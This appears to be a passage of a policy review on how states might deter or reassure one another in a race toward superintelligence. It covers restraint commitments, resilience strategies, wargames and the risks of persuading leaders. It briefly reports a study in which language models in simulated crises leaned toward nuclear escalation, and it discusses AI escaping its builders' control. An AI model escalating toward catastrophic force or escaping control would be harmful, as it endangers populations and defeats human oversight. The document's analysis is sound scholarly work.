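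A promise of restraint may fail in two ways. In the *power-shift problem*, a penalty that would deter the United States from breaking its promise today may no longer deter it once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. In the *type-shift problem*, the people making the promise may be sincere, but power may change them, or their successors may not intend to keep it. Chamberlain faced a simpler problem, because Hitler's assurances were already false when he gave them.

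Patell and Guest's formal models show how large the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint would have to be for rivals to rely on it. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 50 by dominating its rivals, while a restrained one would gain nothing. Both promise restraint, and either would lose 30 if a rival attacked preventively and 10 in reputation if it broke its word. The aggressive government would make the promise to avoid the attack, then break it later for a net gain of 40. If the penalty for breaking the promise were more than 50, even an aggressive government would keep it, and rivals would not need to know which kind they faced.

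Spending money up front to show good intentions doesn't solve the problem, because an aggressive government has even more reason to spend it than a restrained one. In the example, the aggressive government would pay 10 now for the chance to gain 50, while the restrained government only wants to avoid the attack.

Some of Patell and Guest's proposals are therefore meant to make domination impossible or harmful to the country attempting it. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. The United States could also build weapons that work only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest admit that these ideas are speculative and far outside normal policy. A government with a decisive advantage might not need the chips, or might be able to take them back by force,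 and rivals would have to check that it had no unrestricted weapons elsewhere.

More ordinary measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems are trained to follow. Congress could also demand more say over first strikes and covert operations. None of these measures would reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it ruthlessly.

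Most rivals will be less certain, which makes them easier to reassure. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The combined danger is 10 percent, just above the 9 percent threshold for attack in the earlier low-cost example. If restraint lowered the last figure to 30 percent, the danger would fall to 7.5 percent and the rival should wait. The reassurance may also need to last only until the rival expects to catch up.

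Some Americans will object that restraint is a concession to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that its purpose is to spare the United States a costly war. They note that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

### Riding out a rival's advantage

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy requires less trust, because a country that prepares to withstand AI-enabled weapons doesn't need to believe its rival's promises or know exactly how far ahead the rival is. Resilience also makes the country less tempted to attack, because it has less to lose by waiting. In the low-cost example, a state that would keep only 0.1 of the prize after the rival's weapon worked should attack once the danger reaches 9 percent. If resilience let it keep 0.35, the threshold would rise to 18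 percent.

A government has to guess which weapons to prepare for, and preparation takes time, so a fast enough leap in AI could come before its defences were ready. Some defences would also frighten a rival. A missile shield, for example, could make a first strike more feasible by protecting the country that launched it from retaliation. Hardening power grids, hospitals and communications seems less likely to alarm a rival.

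### What strategy games add

There has never been a real race to superintelligence, so some researchers use games to study how one might go. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, in which the losing side often used force. They think a losing state would probably feel justified in attacking because no treaty protected the countries' independence after one of them deployed transformative AI. This is also a reason to negotiate such a treaty, or some form of restraint, before any country has a decisive lead.

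The games provide weak evidence about how likely a war is. Their rules make AI transformative, so the players know the technology will work, while real leaders would have to decide whether to believe that it will. The games are more useful for finding problems that people overlook when they write a plan, such as countries deceiving each other after they agree to slow down.

Researchers have also tested language models in simulated international crises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues that found the models had worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. This finding is a reason for governments to be careful about using such models as military advisers, but it doesn't show how a president or a general would behave.

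### Persuading leaders may raise the risk of attack

Disbelief in superintelligence may be helping to keep the peace at present. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. A leader who thinks this way is unlikely to start a war over a data centre, but is also unlikely to take precautions against losing control of AI. Campaigners who persuade governments to take that danger seriously may also persuade them that a rival's programme is worth attacking.

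The result depends on what leaders come to believe:

| What a leader believes about superintelligence | Reason to race | Reason to attack a rival's project |
|---|---|---|
| It is science fiction | Weak | Weak |
| It would be decisive and its builder could control it | Strong | Strong |
| It would be decisive but would probably escape control | Weak, unless the rival will build it anyway | Strong, unless the rival agrees to stop |

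Telling leaders that AI is uncontrollable is therefore safer in one respect than telling them it will win wars, because they then have less reason to build it. They may still have a reason to attack, since a government that expects a rival's AI to escape control may fear the project even if it trusts the rival's intentions completely. But both governments would then fear the same outcome, so they would have more to gain from an agreement than if each simply wanted to win.

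Attempts to reassure a rival can also alarm it. Patell and Guest warn that if the United States suddenly introduced rules for secret AI weapons, foreign officials could reasonably wonder why and might conclude that such weapons were close. Warnings about China can likewise start a race that China had not joined. Katzke and Futerman add that American talk of lasting military superiority gives Chinese and Russian leaders good reason to worry.

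Keeping leaders sceptical about superintelligence is risky, because they may not stay sceptical. If they ignore the possibility until a rival's AI is visibly improving itself, they will become convinced just when Rendall and colleagues think an attack is most likely, with no inspections in place and little time to arrange any. Leaders who took the possibility seriously years earlier might be more frightened in the meantime, but they would have time to negotiate.
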